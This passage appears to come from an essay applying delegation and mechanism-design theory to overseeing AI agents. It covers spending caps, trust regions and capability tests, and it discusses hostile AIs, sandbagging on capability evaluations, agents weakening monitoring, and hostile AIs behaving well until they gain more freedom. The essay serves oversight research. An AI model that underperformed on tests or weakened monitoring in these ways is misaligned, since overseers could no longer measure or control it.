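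Developers could instead try to make a bound true through training. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs to value each extra unit of resources less than the one before. One suggested target is the utility function

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-0.01w},$$

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. However much it could win, its utility never rises above 1. Suppose such an AI sees a 50% chance of taking over the world's resources and a 51% chance that people will honour an offer of payment. An offer of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate, whereas an AI that valued every dollar equally would want about 98% of everything. If the risk-averse AI were certain of being paid, $70 would be enough. Even a takeover with a 99% chance of success would be worth only about $461 to it.

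The sum grows without limit as success becomes certain, and Forethought accepts that small payments would not restrain an AI that was more confident of winning than of being paid. Too much risk aversion is also a danger, because the AI might prefer a nearly certain theft of $10 to a less certain wage. The training might also fail, since a developer who can't tell what goal she has instilled can't easily tell whether she has instilled caution about resources either. Forethought replies that risk aversion is easier to instil, because a wide range of attitudes to risk would be good enough and developers can reward it accurately. But an AI can be cautious with money and still pursue something that money doesn't buy, in which case its attitude to resources puts no limit on B.

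A designer can also limit what the agent is able to gain. An agent that buys supplies can't divert more than its spending limit, and one with no access to customer records can't sell them. These limits require her to know much less about the agent's objective, but they have to hold in practice, and they may not. OpenAI's coding agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring. Access limits also cap only what the agent can take, so she still has to convert that cap into B, which measures how much the agent values what it takes. Market prices help when the gain is money, but an unmonitored hour or a chance to influence the next model's training has no market price.

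## When pay cannot be relied on, which choices should the agent be allowed?

A principal who can't tell what an agent wants besides pay, or whether it wants pay at all, can still decide what the agent may do. Economists call this delegation, and Bengt Holmström analysed it in *On The Theory of Delegation* (1980). Instead of paying for results, the principal chooses a delegation set, which is the set of actions the agent may take, and the agent picks the one it likes best. An AI agent's spending limit defines a delegation set, and so does its list of permitted tools.

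Delegation is worthwhile when the agent knows a relevant fact, called the state, that the principal doesn't. This section assumes that the agent knows the state and that the principal fixes the set of allowed choices in advance. A principal could instead limit what the agent sees, or widen its permissions after it passes a test.

### Setting one budget

Suppose a client lets an AI agent set the budget for a marketing campaign. The right budget, θ, depends on market conditions that only the agent can see. The client believes it is equally likely to be anything from $100,000 to $200,000, a range she rescales to run from 0 to 1. If the agent spends a on this scale, she loses (a − θ)².

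She could fix the budget at 1/2, for an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. She could instead let the agent spend whatever it likes. An agent with a bias of b would then always spend θ + b, so she would lose b². If she knows only that the bias is at most β in either direction, she loses at most β². Full freedom therefore beats a fixed budget when β is below 1/√12, which is about 0.29, or $29,000.

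A cap can do better than either. Suppose the agent wants to overspend by b and may spend at most c. It gets its way in states below c − b and spends c in the others, so the client's average loss is

$$b^2(c-b) + \frac{b^3}{3} + \frac{(1-c)^3}{3}.$$

This loss is smallest at c = 1 − b, where it equals b² − 4b³/3. By the same argument, the best floor for an agent that wants to underspend by b is b. A client who knows only that the bias is at most β in either direction, with β ≤ 1/2, can therefore allow every budget from β to 1 − β. She then loses at most β² − 4β³/3, and no range would do better even if she knew that the bias was exactly β.

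This works because the agent has the same bias in every state. A moderate limit rarely constrains an agent that overspends when the right budget is low and underspends when it is high. The table gives the client's largest average loss under each rule, using the best range centred on 1/2.

| Largest bias, β | Fixed budget | Full freedom | Best range, same bias in every state | Best range, bias varies with the state |
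|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.078 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

A hostile agent, which wants the client's loss to be as large as possible, should get no discretion at all. If it must stay within d of 1/2, it always picks the end of the range farther from the right budget. The right budget is 1/4 away from the middle on average, so the client loses

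$$\frac{1}{12} + \frac{d}{2} + d^2.$$

Even a range from 0.4 to 0.6 raises her loss from 0.083 to 0.143.

A Bayesian client who assigns probabilities to the agent's bias could offer a choice of ranges to find out which kind of agent she has. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* shows that this is not worth doing if her utility is concave enough, which roughly means that large errors hurt her much more than small ones. She should then set one cap for every agent, whatever her distribution over their preferences.

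### Why the set should have no gaps

The client could also forbid some budgets in the middle. If she knows the agent's preferences exactly, a gap can sometimes push it towards the choice she wants. *Robust Delegation* (Alonso, Gan and Hu, 2026) studies a principal who has a prior over states but takes the worst case over the agent's utility function.

In the main class of preferences studied, the principal knows the agent's ideal action in every state, but not how it ranks the other actions, except that its utility is continuous and strictly quasiconcave in the action. This implies that the agent gains from any move straight towards its ideal. In a wider class, she knows only a set that contains the ideal action. For decisions on a single scale, another class contains agents whose utility is supermodular, meaning that a higher action becomes more attractive as the state rises.

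Suppose the client allows only budgets of 0.25 and 0.75. The right budget is 0.35, she knows that the agent's ideal is 0.45, and her loss is the squared distance between the chosen budget and the right one. The agent may choose 0.25 if it dislikes overspending more than underspending, for a loss of 0.01, or 0.75 if it dislikes underspending more, for a loss of 0.16. If she also allowed everything in between, it would choose 0.45, and her loss would be 0.01. An ideal that falls in a gap between allowed budgets is never worse for her than the worse edge of the gap, because it lies between the two edges.

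The argument extends to several decisions at once, where an action is a point with one coordinate for each decision. The agent never picks an allowed point if another allowed point lies on the straight line between it and the agent's ideal. The agent might pick any of the remaining allowed points, which Alonso and colleagues call the points visible from the ideal.

Suppose the principal fills in the set until it is convex, so that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Every point visible in the new set is a weighted average of points visible in the old one. Because the principal's utility is quasiconcave, a weighted average is never worse for her than the worst of the points averaged. Filling in the set therefore never lowers her guarantee.

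On a single scale, a convex set is an interval, and the best interval is the one Holmström's analysis gives. An interval that is best for some range of possible preferences stays best when the principal widens that range to include more of the main class.

The principal still needs to know something about the agent's ideal action. The result about convex sets holds when she knows only a set that contains that action. But if the set includes every action, the agent might choose anything she allows, so the best delegation set is a single action, as it is for a hostile agent.

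Payments don't improve the guarantee. If the agent's utility can be its pay plus any function in the class, the agent might care so little about the decision that it takes whichever action pays most, regardless of the state. The principal would do better to fix the action herself.

### When uncertainty calls for more freedom

Suppose the agent now sets two budgets, for video and print. The client measures each pair as a change from last year's budgets. The agent's preferred change is equally likely to be any point in a disc of radius 1. The client prefers a change in the same direction but only a fraction λ as large.

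If she knows that the agent wants to be as close as possible to its ideal, she should cap the size of the change at λ/(2 − λ), which is about 0.43 when λ is 0.6. An agent that wants to go further will then move in the right direction and stop at the cap.

If she doesn't know how the agent ranks the alternatives, an agent stopped by the cap might also change direction. Suppose it wants a change of size t and the cap is r, which is smaller. With squared losses, the worst point it might choose costs the client

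$$\lambda^2 t^2 + r^2(1-2\lambda).$$

Replacing r with t gives the loss when the agent gets what it wants, and allowing no change gives a loss of λ²t². A cap is therefore better than no discretion only if λ is above 1/2, and in that case a higher cap is better. So the client should give the agent full freedom if λ is above 1/2 and none if it is below.

When λ is 0.6, a client who knows the agent's preferences caps changes at 0.43. A client who doesn't know them sets no cap and allows even changes of size 1, although she never wants one larger than 0.6. When λ is 0.4, the client who knows the preferences sets a cap of 0.25, and the client who doesn't gives the agent no discretion.

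Political scientists and economists often defend an "ally principle", that a principal should give more discretion to an agent whose preferences are closer to hers. Alonso and colleagues prove a version for agents who agree with the principal on only some decisions. If they agree on enough decisions, she should leave the agent unconstrained on all of them. With squared losses and uniformly distributed states, more than 12 agreed decisions for each disputed one are always enough, and fewer may be enough if the disagreement is small.

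In that case, a client who disagrees with the agent about only the video budget, out of fourteen choices, shouldn't cap that budget, because an agent that hits the cap might change any of the other thirteen. She could cap it safely if she knew that the agent's preferences about each choice were independent of the rest. The result also puts every decision on the same scale from 0 to 1, which limits the harm one disputed decision can do, so it doesn't justify letting an agent sell customer records because the agent writes good slogans.

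### Linking many decisions

*Aligned Delegation* (Frankel 2014) studies a principal who delegates many decisions to one agent. The principal knows the distribution of states but little about the agent's utility. For example, a school may not know whether a teacher likes to give high grades, low grades or too many of both.

The school can ask the teacher to rank the students and then hand out grades from a fixed list. A client with ten campaigns can do the same with budgets, giving the smallest to the campaign the agent ranks lowest. Frankel assumes that the agent's utility has increasing differences (also called supermodularity). Under this assumption, an agent that loves spending and an agent that hates it will both rank the campaigns honestly, because the list already fixes their total spending. Frankel calls a rule aligned delegation if every possible agent acts under it as though it shared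 the principal's preferences.

If the right budgets are independent and uniform on [0, 1], the campaign ranked j-th lowest out of N should get j/(N + 1). The client's average loss per campaign is

$$\frac{1}{6(N+1)}.$$

Under the ranking, the average loss per campaign is 1/12 with one campaign, 0.028 with five and 0.015 with ten. The loss with five campaigns is slightly lower than the best range can guarantee when the bias is at most 0.2, and the ranking needs no limit on the bias.

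No other rule has a better guarantee if the agent might have any utility function with increasing differences. Some such agents care first about total spending, then about how spread out the budgets are, and so on, and consider the states only to break ties. Under any rule, an agent like this ends up with nearly the same list of budgets in every state, so the client might as well choose the best list herself.

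If the campaigns come one at a time, the client can give the agent a list of budgets and let it use each one once. The agent must then compare the current campaign with campaigns it hasn't seen. Agents that would rank the campaigns identically if they saw them all can still disagree about this comparison, so Frankel makes a stronger assumption about the form of their utility. With three campaigns, this quota gives the client 30.5% of what it could gain from a perfectly aligned agent, compared with 50% when the agent sees all three at the start.

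The client can allow more freedom if she knows that the agent has a constant bias, however large. The agent's utility from one campaign is −(a − θ − b)². Expanding the square and adding up the campaigns gives

$$-\sum_i (a_i-\theta_i)^2 + 2b\sum_i a_i$$

plus terms the agent can't affect. If the client fixes the total, the second sum is constant, and the agent divides the money exactly as she would. Her loss falls to 1/(12N) per campaign, or 0.008 with ten. But Frankel notes that this works badly for an agent drawn to moderate or extreme actions. An agent that wants every campaign to have the same budget would give each one 1/2, and the client would lose 0.083 per campaign, as if she hadn't delegated.

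For each rule, the table compares what the client loses on each of ten campaigns when the rule's assumption holds with what she loses if the agent is hostile. Under the fixed-total rule, each budget can be anywhere from −0.4 to 1.4, the smallest range the rule needs.

| Rule | Assumption about the agent | Loss if it holds | Loss if the agent is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every budget fixed at 1/2 | None | 0.083 | 0.083 |
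| Any budget from 0.2 to 0.8 | Constant bias of at most 0.2 | 0.029 | 0.323 |
| Ranking | Increasing differences | 0.015 | 0.288 |
| Fixed total | Constant bias of any size | 0.008 | 1.302 |

In Frankel's model, the agent can want almost any amount of spending, but it must want more where the client wants more. A hostile agent violates this assumption because it wants more where the client wants less.

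### Which preferences are unknown?

Frankel favors fixing the agent's total budget, but Alonso and colleagues advise against it. With two campaigns, a fixed total restricts the agent to a line of possible budget pairs. If its ideal pair is off the line, the straight path from the ideal to any point on the line crosses no other allowed point, so an agent whose other rankings are unknown might choose any of them. Alonso and colleagues prove that such a rule is worse than not delegating at all. The advice differs because Frankel's client knows how the agent weighs one error against another but not how much it wants to spend, while the client in *Robust Delegation* knows the agent's ideal budgets but not how it ranks the alternatives.

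The agent may also care more about some campaigns than others. Zhang and Zhou study an agent whose utility is a weighted sum, with one term for each decision. The designer knows the terms and how the states are distributed, but not the weights. They show that the best guarantee comes from setting a separate rule for each decision. The weights don't matter under separate rules, whereas an agent that had to rank the campaigns and cared only about its favourite might put it first whatever the state.

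A client therefore needs to know which kind of ignorance she has before she links decisions. In the experiment, models tried harder to send money to some recipients than to others, which suggests that AI agents may have unequal weights of this kind. This is a reason for caution about rankings and fixed totals, at least when the agent might care who benefits.

### Dropping the prior over states

So far we have assumed that the client knows how the right budget is distributed, but in a new market she may have no idea. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and evaluates each rule by the client's loss in the worst state. In its model, the agent has a constant upward bias b between 0 and 1.

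If the client picks one delegation set, she can do no better than giving the agent full freedom or a fixed budget. Any allowed budget between b and 1 + b is the agent's ideal in some state, and in that state it overspends by the full b, so a cap no longer helps. Her loss is at most b² with full freedom and at most 1/4 with a fixed budget of 1/2, so she should choose full freedom when b is below 1/2 and a fixed budget when b is above 1/2.

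The client does better by drawing the set of allowed budgets at random. Suppose b is 1/2. With probability 1/3 she fixes the budget at 1/4, and with probability 2/3 she allows anything from 1/2 to 1. She loses most from the fixed budget when the right budget is high, and most from the range when it is 1/2 or less, so her expected loss is never more than 3/16, compared with 1/4 before. As with a random share of output, this protects her only if the draw can't influence the circumstances she is guarding against.

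The best random rule always offers the same low default budget,

$$a_0 = b\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2}e^{1-1/b}\right),$$

and never offers anything between it and 2b − a<sub>0</sub>. Above this gap, it sometimes offers an interval whose ends are random. When b is 1/2, the default is 0.408, the gap ends at 0.592, and the worst-case loss is 0.166. In the lowest state, the agent wants to spend 0.5, which is equally far from both edges of the gap, so it stays at the default. In higher states it wants to spend more and crosses the gap if it can.

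Of the two prior-free papers, only *Delegation without Priors* allows for an uncertain bias. It proves that the same rule is best when the client knows only that the bias is between 0 and b, even if the bias varies with the state. The client must still know the direction of the bias. If b is 1/2 but the agent wants to underspend by 1/2, it wants to spend at most 0.5 and always chooses the default. When the right budget is 1, the client then loses 0.35, while the most she could lose with a fixed budget is 0.25.

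The gap also relies on the agent minding overspending and underspending equally. An agent that minds underspending slightly more may jump the gap in the lowest state, and the client loses at least 0.35 each time. Alonso and colleagues recommend filling gaps for this reason.

*Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026), the September paper from one of the two teams, assumes that the client knows the agent's preferences exactly. The agent's bias can vary in size and direction with the state. The client asks the agent to report the state and draws the budget from a lottery that depends on the report. If the agent tends to overspend, higher reports lead to riskier lotteries, which discourages exaggeration. If the agent responds less to market changes than the client would like, she randomises most around the state where they agree, because a guaranteed budget there would tempt the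 agent to report that state too often.

McGovern and colleagues also consider several decisions, and allow the states to be related in any way. When the agent's preferences about each decision follow the same pattern, a separate rule for each decision has the best guarantee. Frankel's ranking requires the client to know the joint distribution of the states. If she designs it for ten independent campaigns, but the right budget is actually the same for all ten, she still gives them ten different budgets. Her loss is 0.152 per campaign, nearly twice what it would be if she fixed every budget at 1/2.

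## How far should one rely on an AI that may be aligned or hostile?

A client should set every budget herself if she is sure that her agent is hostile, and she can leave every budget to the agent if she is sure that it shares her aims. Fudenberg and Liang study a principal who doesn't know which kind of agent she has. Like the client, she can limit what the agent does, but she can also limit what it knows.

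In their main example, the principal, whom they call a designer, must decide which patients receive a risky treatment. Treating a patient is worth 1 to her if the patient benefits and −1 if not, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. She knows from past records what share of each group benefits (4/9 of patients aged 18 to 39, for example), but not which patients will. An AI could learn more from scans, genetic markers or doctors' notes. Unlike the AI, she doesn't know how these inputs relate to the treatment's success, so she can't check its choices case by case. An aligned AI picks the patients whose treatment is best for her, and a hostile one picks the worst it can find.

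The designer can fix the share of each group that will receive treatment and let the AI choose the patients. She can also select the AI's inputs so that a patient's chance of benefiting, given those inputs, always stays between a floor and a ceiling. With a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1, the inputs could perfectly predict who would benefit. If the floor and the ceiling both equal the group's average, the inputs don't help predict which of its patients would benefit. Her ambiguity set contains every relationship between inputs and benefit that fits these limits and the known average.

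### Weighing the best case against the worst

Every design has two payoffs. In the best case, the AI is aligned and its inputs are as helpful as the limits allow. In the worst case, the AI is hostile and its inputs let it do as much harm as the limits allow. Instead of the max-min criterion, Fudenberg and Liang use the Hurwicz criterion, which Leonid Hurwicz, co-author of the crop-sharing result, proposed in 1951. It puts a weight η between 0 and 1 on the worst case and the remaining weight on the best:

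$$\text{score} = \eta \times \text{worst case} + (1-\eta) \times \text{best case}.$$

A designer with η = 1 follows the max-min criterion. The designs chosen at different values of the weight η form what Fudenberg and Liang call the risk-reward frontier, where the designer can't improve the best case without making the worst case worse.

Let η be 5/8 and suppose that 16 of 36 patients aged 18 to 39 would benefit from treatment. The designer might treat 16 patients and let the AI, which sees everything, choose them. An aligned AI picks the 16 who would benefit, for a gain of 16, while a hostile one picks 16 of the other 20, for a loss of 16. The designer's score is −4, or −1/9 per patient, whereas treating nobody would score 0.

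Now suppose she chooses inputs that leave every patient with at least a 1/3 chance of benefiting, and has the AI treat only 6 of the 36 patients. In the best case, the inputs identify 6 patients who are certain to benefit, and the other 30 have a 1/3 chance each, which accounts for the remaining 10 who would benefit. An aligned AI treats the 6. A hostile AI treats 6 of the others, of whom 2 benefit on average and 4 don't, so the designer loses 2. Her score is 1, or 1/36 per patient, and no other design scores higher.

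The table gives the payoffs for all 36 patients.

| Design | Best case | Worst case | Score at η = 5/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the AI and treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No safeguards | 16 | −20 | −6.5 |
| Treat 16, any inputs | 16 | −16 | −4 |
| Floor of 1/3, AI decides how many to treat | 6 | −10 | −4 |
| Floor of 1/3, treat 6 | 6 | −2 | 1 |

At this weight, the designer needs both safeguards. With only one of them, she does better to ignore the AI.

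The 2025 version of Fudenberg and Liang's paper did not fix a treatment rate. The AI reported how a new attribute was related to success, and the designer treated everyone who would probably benefit according to the report. Suppose that the patients who benefit are exactly the 40% who have the attribute. A hostile AI can report that two-thirds of the patients without the attribute benefit and that none of those with it do. The report matches the known average of 40%, so the designer can't detect the lie, and she treats the 60% of patients who don't benefit. A fixed rate of 40% would have prevented a third of these mistaken treatments.

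### Why unrestricted inputs offer only even terms

With unrestricted inputs, each treatment the designer lets the AI allocate raises her payoff by 1 if the AI is aligned and lowers it by 1 if it is hostile. Letting the AI allocate 6 treatments instead of 16 reduces her possible gain and her possible loss by the same amount.

The terms are the same when most patients benefit. Of ten patients aged 40 to 75, seven would benefit. Without the AI, the designer treats all ten and gets 7 − 3 = 4. If she lets the AI choose three to leave out, an aligned AI chooses the three who wouldn't benefit, and she gets 7. A hostile AI chooses three who would, and she gets 1. Since she either gains 3 or loses 3, with unrestricted inputs she should rely on the AI fully when η is below 1/2 and not at all when it is above.

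With the floor, every patient has at least a 1/3 chance of benefiting, so a hostile AI loses her at most 1/3 per treatment on average, while an aligned AI can still gain her 1.

### Why the best limits are one-sided

The floor has a price. The group's average must stay at p, which is 4/9 here, so raising everyone's minimum chance leaves room for fewer patients who are certain to benefit. With a floor of L and a ceiling of 1, the largest possible share of such patients is (p − L)/(1 − L), and this is the share she should treat. Each treatment adds 1 − η to her score from the best case and takes away η(1 − 2L) for the worst, so her score per patient in the group is

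$$\frac{p-L}{1-L}\,\bigl[1-2\eta(1-L)\bigr].$$

The floor that maximises it is

$$L^* = 1-\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{2\eta}},$$

which is 1/3 when p is 4/9 and η is 5/8. If the formula gives a negative number, she should set no floor, and if it gives p or more, she should ignore the AI.

Lowering the ceiling on patients' chances doesn't help her. Suppose no patient's chance can exceed 7/9. A hostile AI still picks patients at the floor, which lowers her score by 1/3 per treatment, but an aligned AI now raises it by only 7/9 − 2/9 = 5/9. At η = 5/8 these effects cancel, so her score is 0 if she treats up to a quarter of the group. If she treats more, her score is negative, because at most a quarter of the patients can have a chance as high as 7/9.

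The best inputs for this group work like a medical test with no false positives but many false negatives. A positive result proves that the patient will benefit, but a negative one proves little. If most patients benefit, the designer treats everyone by default and the AI chooses whom to leave out. The limits then reverse, so the inputs may prove that treatment will fail but not that it will succeed.

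The table follows the frontier for the 36 younger patients as the designer becomes more cautious.

| Weight on the worst case, η | Floor | Patients treated | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 or less | 0 | 16 | 16 | −16 |
| 0.43 | 0.2 | 11 | 11 | −6.6 |
| 0.625 | 0.33 | 6 | 6 | −2 |
| 0.77 | 0.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 or more | AI ignored | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The early gains carry little risk. Starting from no reliance, the designer can add 2.7 to her best case by risking 0.5. Moving from 11 treated patients to 16 adds 5 to her best case but 9.4 to her possible loss.

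### Which patients to hand over first

A floor can't be higher than the group's average. Among the younger patients it can rise almost to 4/9, at which point a hostile AI costs the designer only 1/9 per treatment. Only one in ten patients over 75 benefits, so their floor can't exceed 1/10 and a hostile AI always costs her at least 0.8 per treatment. An aligned AI gains her 1 in either group. She can therefore protect herself best in groups whose success rate is close to 1/2, where treating and not treating are about equally good. Fudenberg and Liang prove that she should rely on the AI for a group only if

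$$\eta < \frac{1}{1+2\,|p-\tfrac12|}.$$

| Age group | Success rate | Without the AI | Uses the AI if η is below | Best design at η = 5/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 4/9 | Treat nobody | 0.90 | Floor of 0.33, treat 17% |
| 40–75 | 7/10 | Treat everybody | 0.71 | Ceiling of 0.75, treat 94% |
| Over 75 | 1/10 | Treat nobody | 0.56 | Treat nobody |

As she becomes more cautious, she stops using the AI first for the oldest patients and last for the youngest. Without input limits, she would stop using it for all three groups at once, at η = 1/2.

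The cutoffs apply only if a wrong treatment does as much harm as a right one does good. If a wrong treatment did three times as much harm, the cutoff for the youngest group would fall from 0.9 to 0.45.

### An adviser who is honest with a known probability

η reflects both the AI's alignment and how revealing its inputs are, because the best case also requires inputs as revealing as the limits allow. It should therefore not be read as the probability that the AI is hostile. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) separates the two factors. Its AI is only an adviser, which observes evidence of known quality. With a known probability α it reports that evidence honestly, and otherwise it may send any message. The person it advises, say a doctor, makes the decision and may have evidence of her own. She puts weight α on her payoff from honest reports and 1 − α on the worst payoff that dishonest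 reports could give her.

Dworczak and Smolin prove that the decision maker should choose a trust region, take reports inside it at face value, and treat any report outside it as the closest one on the edge. In their example, a doctor decides whether to order more tests for a patient, and an AI reports the probability that the patient is ill. Mistakes in either direction are equally bad, and the AI's evidence and the doctor's are each equally likely to point to any probability from 0 to 1. If the AI is aligned with probability 3/4, the trust region runs from 0.36 to 0.64. When the AI reports 0.95, the doctor treats it as 0.64 and orders tests if her own evidence puts the probability at 0.36 or more. If she trusted the AI completely, 0.05 would be enough.

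Even at α = 0.99, the region only runs from 0.08 to 0.92. An honest adviser seldom has nearly conclusive evidence, while a hostile one would often claim to have it if the doctor believed such reports.

If α is 1/2 or less, she should ignore the AI, because a liar can reverse enough reports to cancel out the honest ones. Cancelling them out is harder when there are more possible states. Suppose a patient has one of three equally likely illnesses, and the adviser knows which one but is honest only 40% of the time. A doctor who follows the advice is right at least 40% of the time whatever the liar does, compared with a third of the time if she guesses. With N possible states, the threshold can be as low as 1/N.

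A doctor who must either treat or not treat, and who has no evidence of her own, should nearly always follow the adviser in every case or in none. For the younger patients, and an adviser that knows exactly who would benefit, she should follow it only if α is above 5/9. This matches the result for Fudenberg and Liang's designer, who without safeguards would rely on the AI only if η were below 4/9. Fixing the treatment rate raises the cutoff for η to 1/2, and input limits raise it to 0.9. Safeguards can therefore make an AI useful to someone who would otherwise be too cautious to follow its advice.

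### How much depends on the assumptions

A real AI may be neither helpful nor hostile. Under the same safeguards, its results will lie between the best and worst cases, but the average may still be poor. If it picks six patients for reasons unrelated to the treatment, such as their wealth, the designer loses 2/3 on average, so an AI that is indifferent to her aim is no use to her. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment for later work. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) treats misalignment as a matter of degree. It argues that handing over every kind of problem requires near-perfect alignment, but that a moderately misaligned AI can still be worth using for particular kinds if it knows more or can do more than the principal.

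An aligned AI with useless inputs would also lose the designer 2/3, because the fixed rate makes it treat six patients. A cap of six would let it treat nobody, and has the same best and worst cases as a fixed rate for this group.

The designer must also know each group's success rate. If the true rate for the younger patients is 0.4 instead of 4/9, the design with a floor of 1/3 and six treatments scores −0.2 instead of 1. A hospital or bank with thousands of similar past cases may know its rates well enough, but a client who gives an AI agent a new kind of job has no such record. A treatment rate also means little for a single large decision.

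Fudenberg and Liang defend the enforceable treatment rate on the grounds that totals are easier to audit than individual decisions. Regulators already use approval rates by group to decide which lenders and employers to examine. The argument is reasonable when people administer the treatment and count the patients, but weaker when the agent can change the software it acts through, as OpenAI's coding agents did when they weakened the company's monitoring. If the floor holds but the rate doesn't, the worst case for the 36 patients falls from −2 to −10.

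I find the input limits the hardest assumption to accept. The designer must be sure that no combination of inputs can push a patient's chance below 1/3, even though she doesn't know how the inputs relate to success. If she knew how they relate, she could often choose the patients herself. Fudenberg and Liang acknowledge that they let her choose any limits, and suggest deriving the possible limits from the statistical properties of real inputs.

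Poorly chosen limits on what a shopping agent can see can backfire. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models access to the profiles or emails of fictional users and asked them to recommend flights, health insurance and doctoral programmes. Eight of the models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users, even when the requests were identical. Hiding the users' financial details cut the price gap for flights from between $92 and $198 to at most $17. Hiding their employment details instead widened GPT-5.5's gap for insurance by 40%, from $122 to $171 a month, because the model relied more on the remaining financial signals. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap for flights was $91 when it could read the whole inbox and $175 when it could open only two emails, possibly because it opened the financial ones first.

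A gap between rich and poor users isn't necessarily harmful, since some wealthy people want better seats. But some agents took wealth into account even when the user had asked for the cheapest option. A limit has to cover everything the AI can infer from all its inputs together, so a designer can't establish one by deleting whichever fields look sensitive.

Fudenberg and Liang's designer also chooses only once. If she could choose repeatedly, she could learn about the AI from early results, but she would risk early harm. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) analyses relationships in which an AI's conduct affects its later permissions. The prospect of more freedom can discipline an AI, but it also gives a hostile one a reason to behave well until it has that freedom.

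### If only the worst case counts

A designer who cares only about the worst case ignores the AI in every group, treating all the patients aged 40 to 75 and none of the others. The AI can improve her best case only if its inputs might show that some patients have more than a 1/2 chance of benefiting and others less. But a hostile AI could then use those inputs to always pick the wrong patients to treat.

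Carroll's principal also plans for the worst, but she gets a positive guarantee because she knows her agent wants its pay. The hostile AI wants nothing the designer could offer it. To gain anything from the AI, the designer has to rule out some of the bad cases. Dworczak and Smolin show one way to do this. A doctor who knows her adviser is honest more than half the time can gain from its advice even if she assumes the worst about the rest of the time.

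The designer still needs a value for α. The weight η can simply express how cautious she is, but α is a factual claim about the AI and can be wrong. Good behavior in training doesn't establish it, since a hostile AI could have behaved the same way.

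## Can tests and rewards make the agent reveal its objective?

A principal can learn more from an agent's behaviour if her tests and rewards give different types of agent reasons to act differently. Bergemann and colleagues work out how much she can learn this way when she has only a prior over the agent's goals, feasible actions and information. In their model, the principal commits in advance to a rule that bases the agent's later rewards and permissions on its reports or test results.

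### What an agent can fake

An agent can fail a test on purpose, but it can't pass one that is beyond its ability. Bergemann and colleagues model this by treating a test result as a certificate that an agent can withhold but can't forge. Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is hard to spot. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that auditors could not reliably tell models trained to underperform from harmless ones, though training on a single correct demonstration restored the hidden performance.

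If developers retrain every model they catch misbehaving, the models that remain may be those that misbehave only when nobody is watching. This can happen without the agent planning it.

The principal could choose among many combinations of tests, interviews and trial periods. A revelation principle lets her consider only rules that ask the agent for its type and tell it what to do, on terms that make honesty and obedience its best choice. These rules can achieve anything the others can. If an agent would have failed a test on purpose under the original rule, the replacement gives it the same outcome for reporting its type honestly. Tian proves a version for relationships in which the agent reports and acts many times.

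The terms must deter the agent from lying, from disobeying, and from doing both together, which Bergemann and colleagues call a double deviation. Take again the client whose agent sets a campaign budget, a, on a scale from 0 to 1 and wants to exceed the right budget, θ, by its bias, b. Suppose the client can also add to or subtract from the agent's reward. If she knew b, she could charge the agent 2b for each unit of budget, because

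$$-(a-\theta-b)^2 - 2ba = -(a-\theta)^2 - 2b\theta - b^2,$$

and only the first term on the right depends on what the agent chooses. It would then pick θ.

Now suppose the agent's bias b is either 0.1 or 0.4 and only the agent knows which. The client asks the agent for b, charges 0.2 or 0.8 per unit accordingly, refunds the average charge (0.1 or 0.4) and forbids budgets outside the range. The agent gains nothing by telling the truth and then disobeying. It also gains nothing by lying and then setting the right budget, because the refund cancels the charge on average. But an agent with a bias of 0.4 gains 0.081 by claiming 0.1, paying the low charge and overspending. An agent with a bias of 0.1 gains the same amount by claiming 0.4, collecting the large refund and underspending to save on the charge.

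Setting a different refund for each report doesn't help. If the client raises one refund to deter one type from lying, she makes that report more attractive to the other type. Their combined gain from lying stays at 0.162, so at least one of them will always lie. Bergemann and colleagues generalize this reasoning into a test. For every loop of types in which each can pose as the next, they check that the types' total gain from doing so is not positive.

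If capable agents can imitate weak ones but not the reverse, imitation can't form a loop. A client can then pay a capable agent to reveal what it can do, because a weak agent can't collect the payment.

### Test first, then permit

Developers often test an AI and then decide how much freedom to give it. In Bergemann and colleagues' example, a test shows the highest action the agent can take, and the principal then caps the agent's actions. The cap is the only reward she offers. She knows how bias varies with capability, so she can also infer the agent's bias from its test score, provided the agent does its best on the test.

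Suppose the agent is equally likely to be weak, able to handle budgets up to 0.8, or strong, able to handle budgets up to 1. The weak agent has a bias of 0.4 and the strong one 0.1. The best cap for a known bias b is 1 − b, so the client would like a cap of 0.6 for the weak agent and 0.9 for the strong one. She can give the looser cap only to an agent that passes a test the weak agent can't pass. The strong agent has no reason to fail on purpose, because failing would get it the tighter cap. The client therefore does as well as if she knew which agent she had.

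If the biases are swapped, the client would like to cap the strong agent's spending at 0.6 and let the weak agent spend as much as it can, up to 0.8. The strong agent then fails the test on purpose to get the looser cap.

| Rule | Average loss if the strong agent is less biased | Average loss if the strong agent is more biased |
|---|---|---|
| One cap of 0.71 for both | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| The ideal cap for whichever type the test indicates | 0.042 | 0.049 |
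| Ideal caps, with the type known | 0.042 | 0.042 |

If the strong agent is more biased, acting on the test is worse than ignoring it. Bergemann and colleagues prove that when bias rises steadily with capability, no schedule of caps based on test scores beats a single cap. If bias rises and then falls with capability, the principal should give moderately capable agents the same cap and loosen it only for those that prove very capable.

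Safety policies from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI require stronger safeguards as a model's dangerous capabilities grow. Such policies are sensible if the developer can measure capability reliably, but they also give a capable model a reason to fail capability tests. Training that draws out hidden performance would help, as would a bonus for passing. In the example, a reward worth 0.1 to the strong agent, on the scale used for losses, would be enough to make it pass the test and accept the cap of 0.6, assuming it values the reward.

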